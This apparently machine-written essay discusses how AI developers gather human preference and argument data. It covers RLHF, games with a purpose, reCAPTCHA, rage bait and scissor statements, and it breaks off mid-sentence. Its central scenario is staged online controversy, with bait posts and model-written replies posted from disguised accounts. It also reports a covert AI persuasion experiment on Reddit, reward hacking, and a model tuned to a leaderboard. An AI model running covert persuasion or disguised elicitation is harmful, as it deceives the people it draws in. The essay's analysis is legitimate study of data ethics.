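# Collecting human preference and argument data through disguised online controversy

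## How human judgments become training data for AI alignment

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on records of human judgment, such as which of two answers a person preferred or which argument changed someone's mind. Developers usually pay people for these judgments, but they also take some from public websites, where people voted and argued for their own reasons. In principle, a developer could start an argument online, hide the reason for it, and keep the replies and votes as training data. Nobody has publicly documented a developer doing this. Whether the idea makes sense depends on what the data is for and how a model learns from it.

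AI alignment is the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, which is difficult partly because nobody can write down precisely what that is. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay urging psychologists and other social scientists to join the field, treats this as a learning problem. Researchers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on their answers, and then have the AI system act in ways that the model rates well. The answers can be unreliable because people judge quickly, often know too little, and have biases that interact differently with different ways of asking a question.

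### Preference pairs and reward models

Annotators usually compare two answers that a language model wrote to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives an example about the capital of France. Answer A reads "Paris." Answer B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the annotator prefers it.

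The stored record, called a preference pair, consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. Someone who only wanted the name of the city might have picked A, and the record would then list A as chosen and B as rejected. The choice of B also doesn't show that B is correct, since both answers can be wrong and the annotator only picks the better one. Some developers let annotators say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but they generally reduce this to chosen and rejected before training. Developers ask for comparisons because judging answers is much easier than writing them. Many people who could not write a decent poem can tell which of two poems is better.

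Preference pairs feed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of the first ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to answer questions. Before this step it merely continues whatever text it receives.
2. They collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much people would approve.
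3. They have the language model write many answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Human preferences enter only at step 2. After that, the reward model's scores replace human judgments, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly, including those the reward model scores highly by mistake.

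To turn a heap of choices into scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^(−1.5) is about 0.223, and 1 divided by 1.223 is about 0.82. The reward model therefore predicts that a person will pick A about 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 in 100. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

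During training, the reward model receives a penalty for each pair equal to −log of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A in the case above, the penalty is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and the training step raises A's score relative to B's. If the person picks B, the penalty is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and the training step raises B's score relative to A's by a much larger amount. Repeating this over a whole dataset yields the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

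The formula has no term for who made the choice or what mood they were in. Lambert points out that the one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and even the design of the screen. Once in the dataset, a choice someone made calmly for an hourly wage looks identical to one made during an argument.

Preference data is also expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing around $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks and much of the early data discarded. Many teams avoid this expense by using AI models as judges, but the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Paying for new data lets them, among other things, choose which texts people judge. This matters because preference data works best when people compare answers from the model being trained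 or a closely related one. Old forum threads can't provide these comparisons because the people in them weren't responding to such models' answers.

### Argument data

Argument data records people disputing a question, often with some sign of which reply persuaded someone. A standard source is r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski et al., 2026) uses 4,263 pairs of comments from the forum. Each pair contains a comment that won a delta and one from the same thread that did not. The dataset's makers matched the two by shared words so that both address the same point.

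This looks like a preference pair, but it means only that the person who opened the thread changed their mind. Predicting that from the text is hard. Labruna and colleagues had five language models, none of them recent, score each comment alone on a scale from 1 to 10. The winning comment got the higher score only 54 to 57 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. The models did better when the researchers had them look for specific tactics, such as distraction or an attack on someone's reputation. The outcome presumably depends partly on the reader.

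*Persuasion Index* (2026) separates argument data into comparisons, in which someone says which of two arguments is more convincing, and outcomes, which record whether a single argument moved someone. The AI company Anthropic released a dataset of outcomes in which readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Another dataset was built from 1,017 conversations in which one participant tried to persuade another to give to charity, and the label is the sum donated.

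Developers want such records partly to find out how persuasive their models are. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, describes a test built on r/changemyview. OpenAI took posts and persuasive replies from the forum and had its models write replies to the same posts. Evaluators saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 grades. A randomly chosen reply from GPT-4o, o1 or o3-mini was rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI did not post the AI replies on the forum, so no users unknowingly argued with a machine, but the human replies came from people who had written them for a different purpose.

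A second use of human judgments is in debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have come up with all these arguments alone but can follow them. Proponents hope that true and useful answers win when both sides argue well. But if the judge is biased, training could produce debaters that exploit the bias, so it matters which arguments convince people and whether those arguments are good.

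The evidence on debate is mixed, and it gives developers some reason to keep using human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the contrast in its title, based on an experiment in which each human participant judged a single debate. It also cites earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate has had an early success as a training method that uses AI feedback instead of human feedback. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that it reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The paper names tasks that can't be checked automatically as an important next step. Most questions that people argue about online are of that kind.

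The remaining use of human judgments is to adapt models to ethical scenarios. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 95 papers, found several projects that gathered feedback for this purpose. A vote alone on a moral question shows little about what the voter considered. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that asking whether someone prefers A or B in light of a particular argument may give a more accurate answer than asking for the preference alone. A thread in which people give reasons, face objections and sometimes concede contains at least some of the material needed to ask such questions.

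### Asked, found and provoked

Developers can ask for judgments, find them, or provoke them. Asking means consented labeling, in which people know they are giving data, know roughly what it is for, and can decline. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, nearly all the projects that used human feedback on large language models relied on crowdworkers of this sort. A few used found data, meaning posts, votes and replies that people had produced for their own reasons. Some of these took material from Reddit or the programming site Stack Overflow and treated the site's ratings as labels, for instance to train a reward model before training it on paid comparisons. Kirk and colleagues write that in such cases social media users "unknowingly become the 'raters'".

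Provoking is disguised elicitation, in which the collector both conceals the purpose and takes some action that causes people to produce the data.

When a data vendor pays a rater to compare chatbot answers, the rater makes judgments that would not exist without the job. This is still consented labeling, because the rater knows what the work is. It would no longer be consented if the vendor lied about the purpose.

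Suppose a company copies ten years of threads from a forum. The people who wrote them never expected this and may be angry when they find out, but the threads are still found data because those people would have written the same words if the company had never existed.

Finally, someone working for a developer posts an opinion he does not hold, such as that guests who take off their shoes are being rude. Under it he posts two replies written by the developer's newest model, from accounts that look like ordinary users, and he records which one people upvote and how they argue back. This is disguised elicitation, because he started the argument and the people in it don't know why. Unlike the company with the old threads, he gets reactions to the current model's writing, and they come from people who, unlike the vendor's annotators, are not following a client's instructions. Lambert lists as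 an open question whether paid annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

A chatbot that shows a user two answers side by side and asks which is better is one borderline case. The chatbot prompts the judgment, but whether its purpose is concealed depends on what the company told the user and how visibly.

### What is on record

Using disguised accounts to draw out behaviour and training a model on the result are both documented practices, and the closest precedent combined them more than a decade before ChatGPT. In *Uncovering Social Spammers* (2010), Lee, Caverlee and Webb set up decoy profiles on MySpace and Twitter to attract spammers. Their 51 MySpace decoys, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C., logged everyone who sent an unsolicited friend request and gathered 1,570 profiles in four months. The researchers then trained a program to recognise spammers,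 using a sample of these profiles together with legitimate ones. However, they collected examples of spam rather than judgments about which text is better, and the decoys did not need to start an argument.

Others have started disguised arguments online for purposes that, as far as anyone knows, did not include collecting training data. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that researchers had secretly run AI accounts on r/changemyview to see whether AI could change people's minds. In late 2024 the programmer Simon Willison described, in *A polite disagreement bot ring is flooding Bluesky*, bots on that social network that replied to posts with polite disagreement, apparently to goad people into arguing further. He could not say what the operators gained, but one theory he passed on was that somebody was refining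 a tool to rent out. Disguised posts can also be used to influence existing AI systems. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides had spammed a forum for biohackers to steer what chatbots and AI search tell their users.

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI developer staging a controversy under a false purpose to gather preference data. This is weak evidence that no developer has done so, because developers disclose so little about where their data comes from. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires data. OpenAI had named only broad categories, such as publicly available information and information from partners, users and human trainers. The first category could include both staged quarrels and genuine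 threads copied from the web, and nobody outside the company could tell which it contained.

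## Games with a purpose: labeling work done as play

People will label data for free if the labeling is fun, and researchers have used this for more than twenty years. A game with a purpose is a game that produces useful data or computation as a by-product of play. The players want to win or pass the time, and the organisers keep what they type. People in a staged quarrel would also produce data while focused on something else, and these games are the best-documented examples of a similar method. The games differ a lot in how much the players knew about the data collection.

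### The ESP Game

In the early 2000s, search engines used the text around a picture to work out what it showed, and this often failed. Von Ahn and Dabbish reported in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) that Google's first image result for "car" was at one point a map of Chicago. Paying people to label every picture on the web would have been very expensive, so the two computer scientists built a game to collect the labels.

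The ESP Game pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. They can't send messages or see each other's guesses. Each types words until both have typed the same one, which earns them points and brings up the next picture. They have two and a half minutes to match on as many pictures as they can. Suppose the picture shows a leather bag. One player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", while the other types "handbag" and then "purse". They match on "purse", which becomes a label for the picture. Their only instruction is to think like each other, but the picture is all they have in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match.

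The next pair to get this picture sees "purse" on a list of taboo words, which they may not type. The pair after that sees two taboo words, and the list can grow to six. Later players therefore have to find more specific words, and the picture collects several labels. The game retires the picture when pairs repeatedly pass on it.

The match also serves as the quality check, because someone who types nonsense will almost never match a stranger. Friends could cheat by logging in together and agreeing on a word, so the server waited for the next half-minute mark before pairing new arrivals at random, and it never paired two players with the same internet address. A large group might still have agreed to type "a" for every picture. The average time to a match would then have dropped sharply, and the server could have paired players with recordings of earlier games instead of each other.

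In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, and 33 of them played more than a thousand games each. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing continuously could put one label on each of the 425 million pictures then in Google's index in 31 days. They also showed the labels for 20 pictures to 15 people who had never played. On average, these people said they would use 85 percent of a picture's labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and they found fewer than 2 percent unrelated to the picture. According to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013), Google licensed the idea in 2006 and ran its own version, Image Labeler, until September 2011.

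However, *Rethinking the ESP Game*, by Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, pointed out that the scoring encourages obvious labels, since those are the most likely to match. If a picture already has the labels "sky" and "cloud", "blue" is a safe guess, but a program could have predicted it from the other two. A player who notices something unusual gains nothing by typing it.

### Three designs

By 2008, games of this kind followed three basic designs. The ESP Game uses one of them, output agreement, in which two players see the same thing and win by giving the same answer.

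In an inversion-problem game, one player describes something and the other guesses what it is. Verbosity, which collected common-sense facts, gave one player a word such as "milk". That player sent clues like "it is white", and both won when the partner guessed the word. False clues would have made the word harder to guess, so the game could store the clues from successful rounds as probable facts.

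The third design is input agreement, which Law and von Ahn introduced in *Input-Agreement*. In their game TagATune, two players each hear a sound clip, type descriptions that the other can read, and then decide whether they are hearing the same clip. Two strangers may never think of the same word for a piece of music, but they can usually tell whether their descriptions fit the same piece. The descriptions become labels for the clips.

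In all three designs the players win together or not at all, so an honest answer is usually the best move. The organisers can gain further confidence by making several pairs repeat the task. If each pair is right at least half the time, and the game accepts an answer only after n pairs have given it, the answer is correct with a probability of at least:

1 − (1/2)^n

With five pairs, that comes to about 97 percent, assuming the pairs make their mistakes independently. If most people share a misconception, pair after pair will agree on it, and the game will record it as correct.

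### What the players knew

Foldit was the most open of these projects about its scientific purpose, which is a large part of its appeal. The University of Washington released it in 2008 as a puzzle game in which players bend and twist a protein on the screen, looking for its most stable shape. A program computes the score from the shape, so the game needs no second player to check the answer. In 2011, players worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, a problem researchers had failed to solve for over a decade. The scientists listed the players' teams as co-authors on the resulting paper.

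It is less clear whether ESP Game players knew they were labeling images. Von Ahn and Dabbish introduced the game by asking what would happen if people labeled images "without realizing they were doing so", and the rules of play didn't mention labels. They don't report whether the website explained what the words were for. Google called its version Image Labeler, which made the purpose clear. Even players who never learned the purpose revealed only which words they associated with pictures, such as "dog" for a picture of a dog.

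reCAPTCHA kept the hidden usefulness and dropped the fun. A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to keep out automated programs, traditionally by making visitors type some distorted letters. von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA* (2008), estimated that people solved more than 100 million of these a day, and they put the effort to use in digitising old books and newspapers. Two text-recognition programs first read each scanned page. If they disagreed about a word, or read something that wasn't in the dictionary, the system showed the word to people.

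Each visitor saw two words in random order. One was a control word, whose correct reading the system already had, and the other was a word that the programs had failed to read. Visitors who got the control word right could enter the site, and the system counted their reading of the other word as one vote. Each program's reading counted as half a vote, and a reading needed 2.5 votes to be accepted. Two people who agreed with each other and with one of the programs were enough (1 + 1 + 0.5). If both programs had misread the word, three people had to agree. On a sample of 24,080 words from old *New York Times* articles, the system got 99.1 percent right, compared with 83.5 percent for a standard text-recognition program. The system deciphered over 440 million words in its first year.

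Some visitors knew that reCAPTCHA helped digitize books and liked the idea. Von Ahn and colleagues found many blog posts praising it and thought its purpose partly explained why people complained less about reCAPTCHA than about other tests. But one prompt that Google used after buying the system mentioned only the need to prevent automated sign-ups.

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had typed two such words in 2014 to open a Gmail account, sued Google for extracting unpaid labor without disclosing it. The judge, Corley (2016), dismissed the case in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*. She assumed for the sake of argument that Google had not disclosed the purpose of the second word, but California consumer law also required the omission to matter to the user's decision and to cause her a loss. Rojas-Lozano had never claimed that she would have given up a free email account if she had known, and her lawyer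 told the court that he hadn't asked her. Corley reasoned that Google's profit did not show that Rojas-Lozano had lost anything, and that no reasonable consumer would expect to be paid for a few seconds of typing.

Corley also held that one of the statutes didn't apply because reCAPTCHA was neither a good nor a service. In *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, a post on his law blog, Goldman (2016) admitted that he didn't fully understand this third category and predicted that other defendants would cite it. Much of the rest of the ruling depended on how little Google had asked of users. Someone who spends an evening defending their religion against a fake opponent could more plausibly claim that they wouldn't have taken part had they known.

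In the mobile game Pokémon Go, people walk around to catch creatures, and for some years they could also earn rewards by scanning real places with their phone cameras. Players knew they were making scans but had little idea how these would be used. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026), relaying an investigation by the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, put the total at nearly 30 billion scans. The scans reportedly helped train a model that lets machines find their position without GPS, owned by Niantic Spatial, a company spun out of the game's original developer. In late 2025, Niantic Spatial and Vantor, a defence software company, announced that Vantor would deploy the system in drones and other military robots. One player told *Trouw* that he had never imagined his game could have military uses.

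In a June 2026 statement, Niantic Spatial stressed that players had chosen to switch scanning on, under the terms of service that applied at the time. TMTPost carried the statement in a Chinese news brief, *Niantic Spatial回应《宝可梦GO》数据泄露问题*. Scopely now owns the game, and *Pokémon Go Data Wasn't Shared With Drone Company, Niantic Spatial Says* (Shepard, 2026) reported that Niantic Spatial no longer receives data from it. *Niantic Spatial Explains Why They Did Not And Cannot Sell Pokemon Go* (Parreno, 2026) added that the Vantor deal does not include the data and that Niantic Spatial has no rights to it. This last claim conflicts with the NL Times report that the scans had become the company's property.

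These denials don't show what data the model was trained on, because a company can stop receiving data, or lose its rights to it, and still own a model trained on it. A spokesperson had earlier confirmed that the scans trained an "early version" of the model, and Vantor would not confirm to *Trouw* whether they also trained the version it plans to deploy.

The personality quiz behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal concealed the most. In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan gave a personality test to roughly 270,000 people through a Facebook app. The app also copied data about their Facebook friends, and by Facebook's estimate it reached up to 87 million people. Kogan was working with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to predict people's personalities for political advertising. The quiz scores served as labels for training a model that predicted someone's personality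 from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Users were promised that the app would not collect their names, but it did. The model could also score their friends, who had not taken the quiz and mostly did not know it existed. The US Federal Trade Commission later ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

### Games that collect preferences

The ESP Game, reCAPTCHA and Foldit work because their questions have correct answers. For example, a smudged word in an old newspaper was printed as one particular word. Preferences are harder to check, because two people can honestly prefer different things.

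One solution is to reward players for agreeing anyway. In Matchin, a game from 2009, two players saw the same two pictures and each picked the one they thought the other would prefer. They scored when their picks matched. This gives the organisers a check on the answers, but it means the game measures what people believe to be popular instead of what they like themselves. A player who prefers an unusual picture to a sunset should still pick the sunset, because the other player probably likes sunsets.

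The Moral Machine openly presented itself as a way of gathering human views on moral decisions by machines. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab put it online in 2016 to find out whom people think a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. A player might have to choose between hitting an elderly man who is crossing legally and hitting two children who are not. After 13 such dilemmas, the site showed players how their choices compared with everyone else's, and many shared the result. The site gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT later trained a model on the choices of some 1.3 million players to vote on new dilemmas in their place.

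The Moral Machine shows that huge numbers of strangers will judge moral questions without being paid or deceived. But it had no way to distinguish considered choices from jokes, so it counted both equally.

*GameLabel-10K* (2024) describes an attempt to collect preferences over AI output inside an ordinary game. Players of Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game, could usually earn in-game currency by watching an advertisement, and the researchers let them label pictures instead. Each player saw a prompt and two AI-generated images and picked the one that matched the prompt better. Before starting, players saw a slideshow saying that the researchers would use their labels in a study, and they had to agree.

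As in reCAPTCHA, some questions were controls, in which one image came from a completely different prompt. Players who did badly on these went back to watching advertisements. In three weeks, 188 players produced just under 10,000 usable labels, at a cost of about $8 in lost advertising revenue.

The labels were mediocre. The average player got 74 percent of the control questions right, while random clicking would get 50. If players either saw the answer or guessed, they guessed about half the time. Since the worst players were removed early, the average label came from someone with 83 percent accuracy, which still implies guessing on about a third of the questions. Only sixteen players supplied nearly half of the labels, and one supplied more than 2,000. The dataset is public, but it is so small that it amounts to a trial of the method.

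Chatbot Arena, an influential website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, lets anyone type a question and get answers from two unnamed chatbots. The user votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote the answers. The site uses the votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. It tells users that it may share or publish their conversations. The project has since become a company called Arena, which sells evaluations to AI developers. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026.

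Arena does not check each vote against a partner's answer or a control question. Because users write their own questions, usually only one person judges a given pair of answers. Arena relies on collecting many votes. Random errors should even out, but a taste that most voters share will not, and developers can tune their models to it. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, and that version ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

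### Does play give better data than pay?

In the essay *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also published as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*), Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that AI developers rely too much on money. Their main psychological evidence is a classic experiment with preschool children who liked to draw. Some were promised a reward for drawing. Once the rewards stopped, these children drew less in their free time than the others, and the drawings they had made for the reward were rated slightly worse.

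Santy and colleagues think that workers paid a few cents per task learn to finish quickly, and may now let a chatbot do the task. The organisers respond with more money and tighter control, which makes the work feel even less like the worker's own. Games might avoid this because people play them willingly, while the rules still let the organisers decide what kind of data they get.

The argument is somewhat persuasive as a criticism of very dull, badly paid work, but the experiment is a poor comparison for annotation. The children already liked drawing, so a reward could reduce their enjoyment, whereas hardly anyone compares chatbot answers for hours as a hobby. Santy and colleagues also acknowledge research in which better pay led to better work.

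Evidence from the games doesn't clearly show that play improves labels. The nearest thing to a direct test was done with the ESP Game. von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people outright to describe 20 pictures and compared their words with the game's labels. For every picture, these people came up with at least five of the game's six labels. The players therefore did about as well as people who knew they were describing pictures, which is impressive for a game but doesn't show that play improved the labels. reCAPTCHA gives more reason to doubt that play matters. Its users were neither paid nor entertained, and many found such tests annoying, yet their transcriptions were about as accurate as those of professionals, mostly because of the control words and the voting.

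*GameLabel-10K* doesn't test the theory well, because its players worked for in-game currency. Putting a task inside a game doesn't turn it into play.

The fun of a game also wears off, and Santy and colleagues concede that they know of no lasting effort to collect machine-learning data through games. Arena may be an exception if one counts it as a game, but its users also get free access to expensive models. That makes it more like another of their examples, the robot vacuum cleaner, which gathers data about rooms while cleaning them for its owner. The lasting projects they find, such as Foldit and the astronomy site Zooniverse, belong to other sciences, and their participants know what the work is for. This suggests that trust may matter more than fun in keeping a project going.

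The same essay contains the best argument for collecting data from quarrels. Santy and colleagues count Reddit among the places where people produce some of the best data, because people there write about things they care about, without being paid. Someone who is angry about a post on shoes in the house won't have a chatbot write the reply to save time. But Santy and colleagues also report that when Stack Overflow users learned that others were profiting from their answers, some altered or deleted their posts to hinder AI training. A developer caught staging quarrels could expect at least as much resentment, and users would resent the forum too.

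### Agreement and quarrel

The ESP Game and reCAPTCHA can rely on strangers' answers because the strangers answer separately. When three people who have never met all read a smudged word as "morning", the word is probably "morning". In a thread, people read each other's comments and see the votes before they write, so when ten people make the same point, the later ones may have copied the first.

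Two ESP players score nothing until they agree, so they keep guessing, whereas in an online quarrel disagreement keeps the thread going and produces the data. If everyone replied that guests should take their shoes off, the organiser would have little to collect.

The organiser could borrow some of the games' methods, for example by posting the same bait in several forums and comparing the replies. That would show whether different crowds react alike, but not whether anyone meant what they wrote. A control question would be hard to add because a dispute over manners or morals has no correct answer to check against. The delta on r/changemyview comes closest to a check, but it isn't an independent judgment because whoever awards it can read the other replies first.

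## Bait: why provocation draws out replies

Games motivate strangers to write by awarding points. Someone collecting arguments through online posts has no points to award, so the post itself has to make people want to reply.

### What counts as bait

Bait is a post written to provoke replies, in which the author pretends to hold a view or hides his reason for posting. A developer's employee does both if he pretends to think that guests are rude to take off their shoes and doesn't tell readers that he wants their replies as training data. If he really held that view, the post would still be bait because he hid his reason for posting it.

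An honest unpopular opinion is not bait, even if it annoys many people. Someone who wants dogs kept out of cafés and says so may get two hundred furious replies, but the people replying correctly believe that the poster means it. A devil's advocate who says she is arguing against her own view doesn't mislead anyone either, but the same text becomes bait if she leaves that out.

Clickbait seeks clicks rather than replies, so its headline holds back information that people must click to find. *From Detection to Characterization* (Qi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clickbait, which often relies on curiosity, from rage bait, which relies on frustration, offence or conflict. The definition in *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (Oxford University Press, 2025) adds that people typically post rage bait to increase traffic or engagement. Rage bait and bait overlap only partly.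 A columnist who means every insulting word and openly wants more readers writes rage bait but deceives nobody. A post that deliberately puts a national park in the wrong state is bait, though it may not make anyone angry.

Trolling for fun is harder to distinguish from disguised data collection, because trolls also post bait. A troll enjoys the uproar and has no use for the replies afterwards, whereas a data collector would be content with a calm thread as long as people gave their reasons. Readers and moderators can't see this difference in motive.

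### Wrong answers

According to Cunningham's Law, a piece of internet folklore, the best way to get the right answer online is to post the wrong one instead of asking a question. Steven McGeady, a former Intel executive, coined the name in 2010 and credited the idea to Ward Cunningham, the inventor of the wiki, who denies having suggested it. The trick is older than the internet. Boing Boing's *Watch Cunningham's Law fail when used in real life* (2022) compares it to a French saying about preaching the false to learn the true, and notes that Sherlock Holmes sometimes used it.

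A mistake plausibly draws more replies than a question because it gives readers something definite to fix, while a question requires them to know the answer and write it out. Ignoring a mistake also means letting other people believe it.

The journalist Kevin Donnellan tested the law for a week for The Outline's *I spent a week being wrong online*. He posted false claims under three invented names, mostly on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit, and avoided politics. Twitter users ignored nearly everything, but when he put Yellowstone, the Grand Canyon and Yosemite in the wrong states, members of Facebook tourism groups responded with a flood of advice and good-humoured teasing. On Reddit he asked what would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been assassinated, and mentioned that the archduke had been stabbed. Someone pointed out that he was shot, but other people were so keen to discuss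 the question that they missed the error. In an astronomy group with 240,000 members, he posted a picture of a volcano that he said was on Mercury, and people liked it for hours before two of them told him that the volcano is on Venus.

Donnellan had expected abuse, but the first unkind reply came on the fifth day, when someone called him a buffoon over a photo of a wasp in a top hat. He concluded that the law was "a bit of a stretch", since the forums that corrected him would also have helped if he had simply asked. He didn't post plain questions for comparison, so this is only his impression. The silence on Twitter may also have had little to do with wrong answers, because his accounts were new and had no followers.

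Some better evidence comes from errors that nobody planted. *SEAM* (2026) describes an AI system that kept a memory of a local community's posts and responded to new posts with connections to older ones. Members wrote follow-ups to these responses several times as often as they rated them. Twenty-one people wrote 155 unprompted follow-ups, about a quarter of which corrected the system or added to the original post. One correction concerned a pet rat that the system had recorded as a cat. People will evidently correct mistakes about their own lives, although the study didn't test whether wrong responses drew more replies than right ones.

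Such corrections would be of limited use to a developer who wants to know what people prefer, because it is easy to look up which state Yellowstone is in. To learn about preferences, the developer needs a question on which people can disagree without anyone being factually wrong.

### Scissor statements

The most extreme version of such bait appears in *Sort by Controversial*, a 2018 short story by the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, a company trains a neural network on a huge archive of Reddit comments to predict what will be controversial. The network then writes its own statements. Each looks obviously true to some people and obviously false to others, and neither group can believe that the other is serious.

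In the passage that Boing Boing reprinted, the statement is a plan for restructuring the company's code. The narrator finds the plan so terrible that he thinks the network has malfunctioned. His colleague Shiri thinks it describes what they are already doing. They ask two senior programmers, who split the same way, and soon all four are fighting. The story calls the program Shiri's Scissor, and people now use "scissor statement" for any such sentence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scissors statements*, defines it as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement, because many people disagree sharply about it and care a lot.

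Nobody has shown that scissor statements as powerful as those in the story exist. The photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold was similar in that each group found its own answer obvious, but hardly anyone had a stake in the dress's colour.

Someone later asked a free version of ChatGPT to write real scissor statements and posted the results on a forum. Readers complained that the statements merely took sides in well-known controversies and used obnoxious wording. That model is long out of date, so its failure shows little about what current models could write.

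*scissors statements for president*, another LessWrong post, offers a guess at how a divisive choice might affect both sides at once. People on each side may be voting mostly against the other candidate. They may be right about that candidate's faults but miss those of their own. If so, a vote count would show how people split but not which faults each side had noticed.

### Ragebait on Japanese X

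Ordinary provocation can draw replies even when it is nothing like a scissor statement. Qi and colleagues studied it in a 1 percent sample of Japanese-language activity on X, then called Twitter, from October 2022 to June 2023. They first used GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI language model, to screen 20,000 posts for ones that seemed intended to provoke readers and likely to anger or disgust them. It flagged 822, or about 4 percent. The researchers trained a simple detector on these, used it to find 30,000 more candidates, and screened those with GPT-5.4 mini too. They then trained a final detector, which combines the votes of three small language models, on the enlarged collection, half ragebait and half not. On new posts, it agreed with GPT-5.4 mini 84 percent of the time.

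The detector then flagged 6.4 percent of 17.4 million posts as ragebait. For posts that appeared at least five times in the sample, the researchers tracked how fast likes, reposts, replies and quotes (reposts with the user's own comment attached) grew, adjusting for the author's number of followers. Likes grew at almost the same rate for ragebait as for other posts, and reposts grew only slightly faster. Replies and quotes grew clearly faster for ragebait, from the first few hours until several days later.

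Another model labeled the emotions in the replies and quotes. It could assign several emotions to the same text, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Emotion | Replies to ragebait | Replies to other posts | Quotes of ragebait | Quotes of other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26.6% | 4.3% | 35.5% | 6.4% |
| Disgust | 57.2% | 19.4% | 69.5% | 21.2% |
| Joy | 48.6% | 81.6% | 43.1% | 82.7% |

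Anger was about six times as common in replies to ragebait as in replies to other posts. But 48 percent of the replies to ragebait were positive in tone, presumably often because the person replying agreed with the post.

One of the study's examples of ragebait is a remark that people who call themselves "neither right-wing nor left-wing" are almost always right-wing. The person who posted it may have wanted to provoke replies or may have believed it, and a program that reads only the text can't distinguish the two. The study therefore measures posts that look provocative, and some of these are sincere but unpopular opinions.

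People also found the judgment hard. Two crowdworkers labeled 200 posts, half of which GPT-5.4 mini had flagged. Each agreed with the model about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and they agreed with each other 78.5 percent of the time. The detector's 84 percent comes from a test in which half the posts were ragebait. The actual site has a much smaller share of ragebait, so false alarms probably make up more of the posts flagged there.

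The anger figures are partly circular because GPT-5.4 mini had instructions to pick posts likely to make readers angry, so angry replies partly confirm that it picked well. The topics also differed. Party politics, moral conflict, vaccines and gender or discrimination made up 52 percent of the content of ragebait posts but only 15 percent of the content of other posts, and even a calm post about vaccines may draw angry replies. Because the comparison is observational, it can't separate the effect of provocation from the effect of topic.

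### Opposing comments on Facebook

Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, held the topic constant in an experiment. They showed about a million Facebook users the same advertisement for Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, and randomly varied the comments under it.

To gather comments, the researchers advertised posts on five racial justice issues to about 135,000 people in early 2025. They chose Facebook settings that would reach the people most likely to respond, and collected around 1,500 direct comments. It is hard to say whether this campaign was disguised. Color of Change had approved the posts and agreed with them, so nobody was faking an opinion, but commenters may not have known that the researchers were also running the posts to collect material for an experiment. Donati and Song used real comments partly for ethical reasons, so that people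 would not unknowingly read invented ones, as users did in the covert experiment on r/changemyview.

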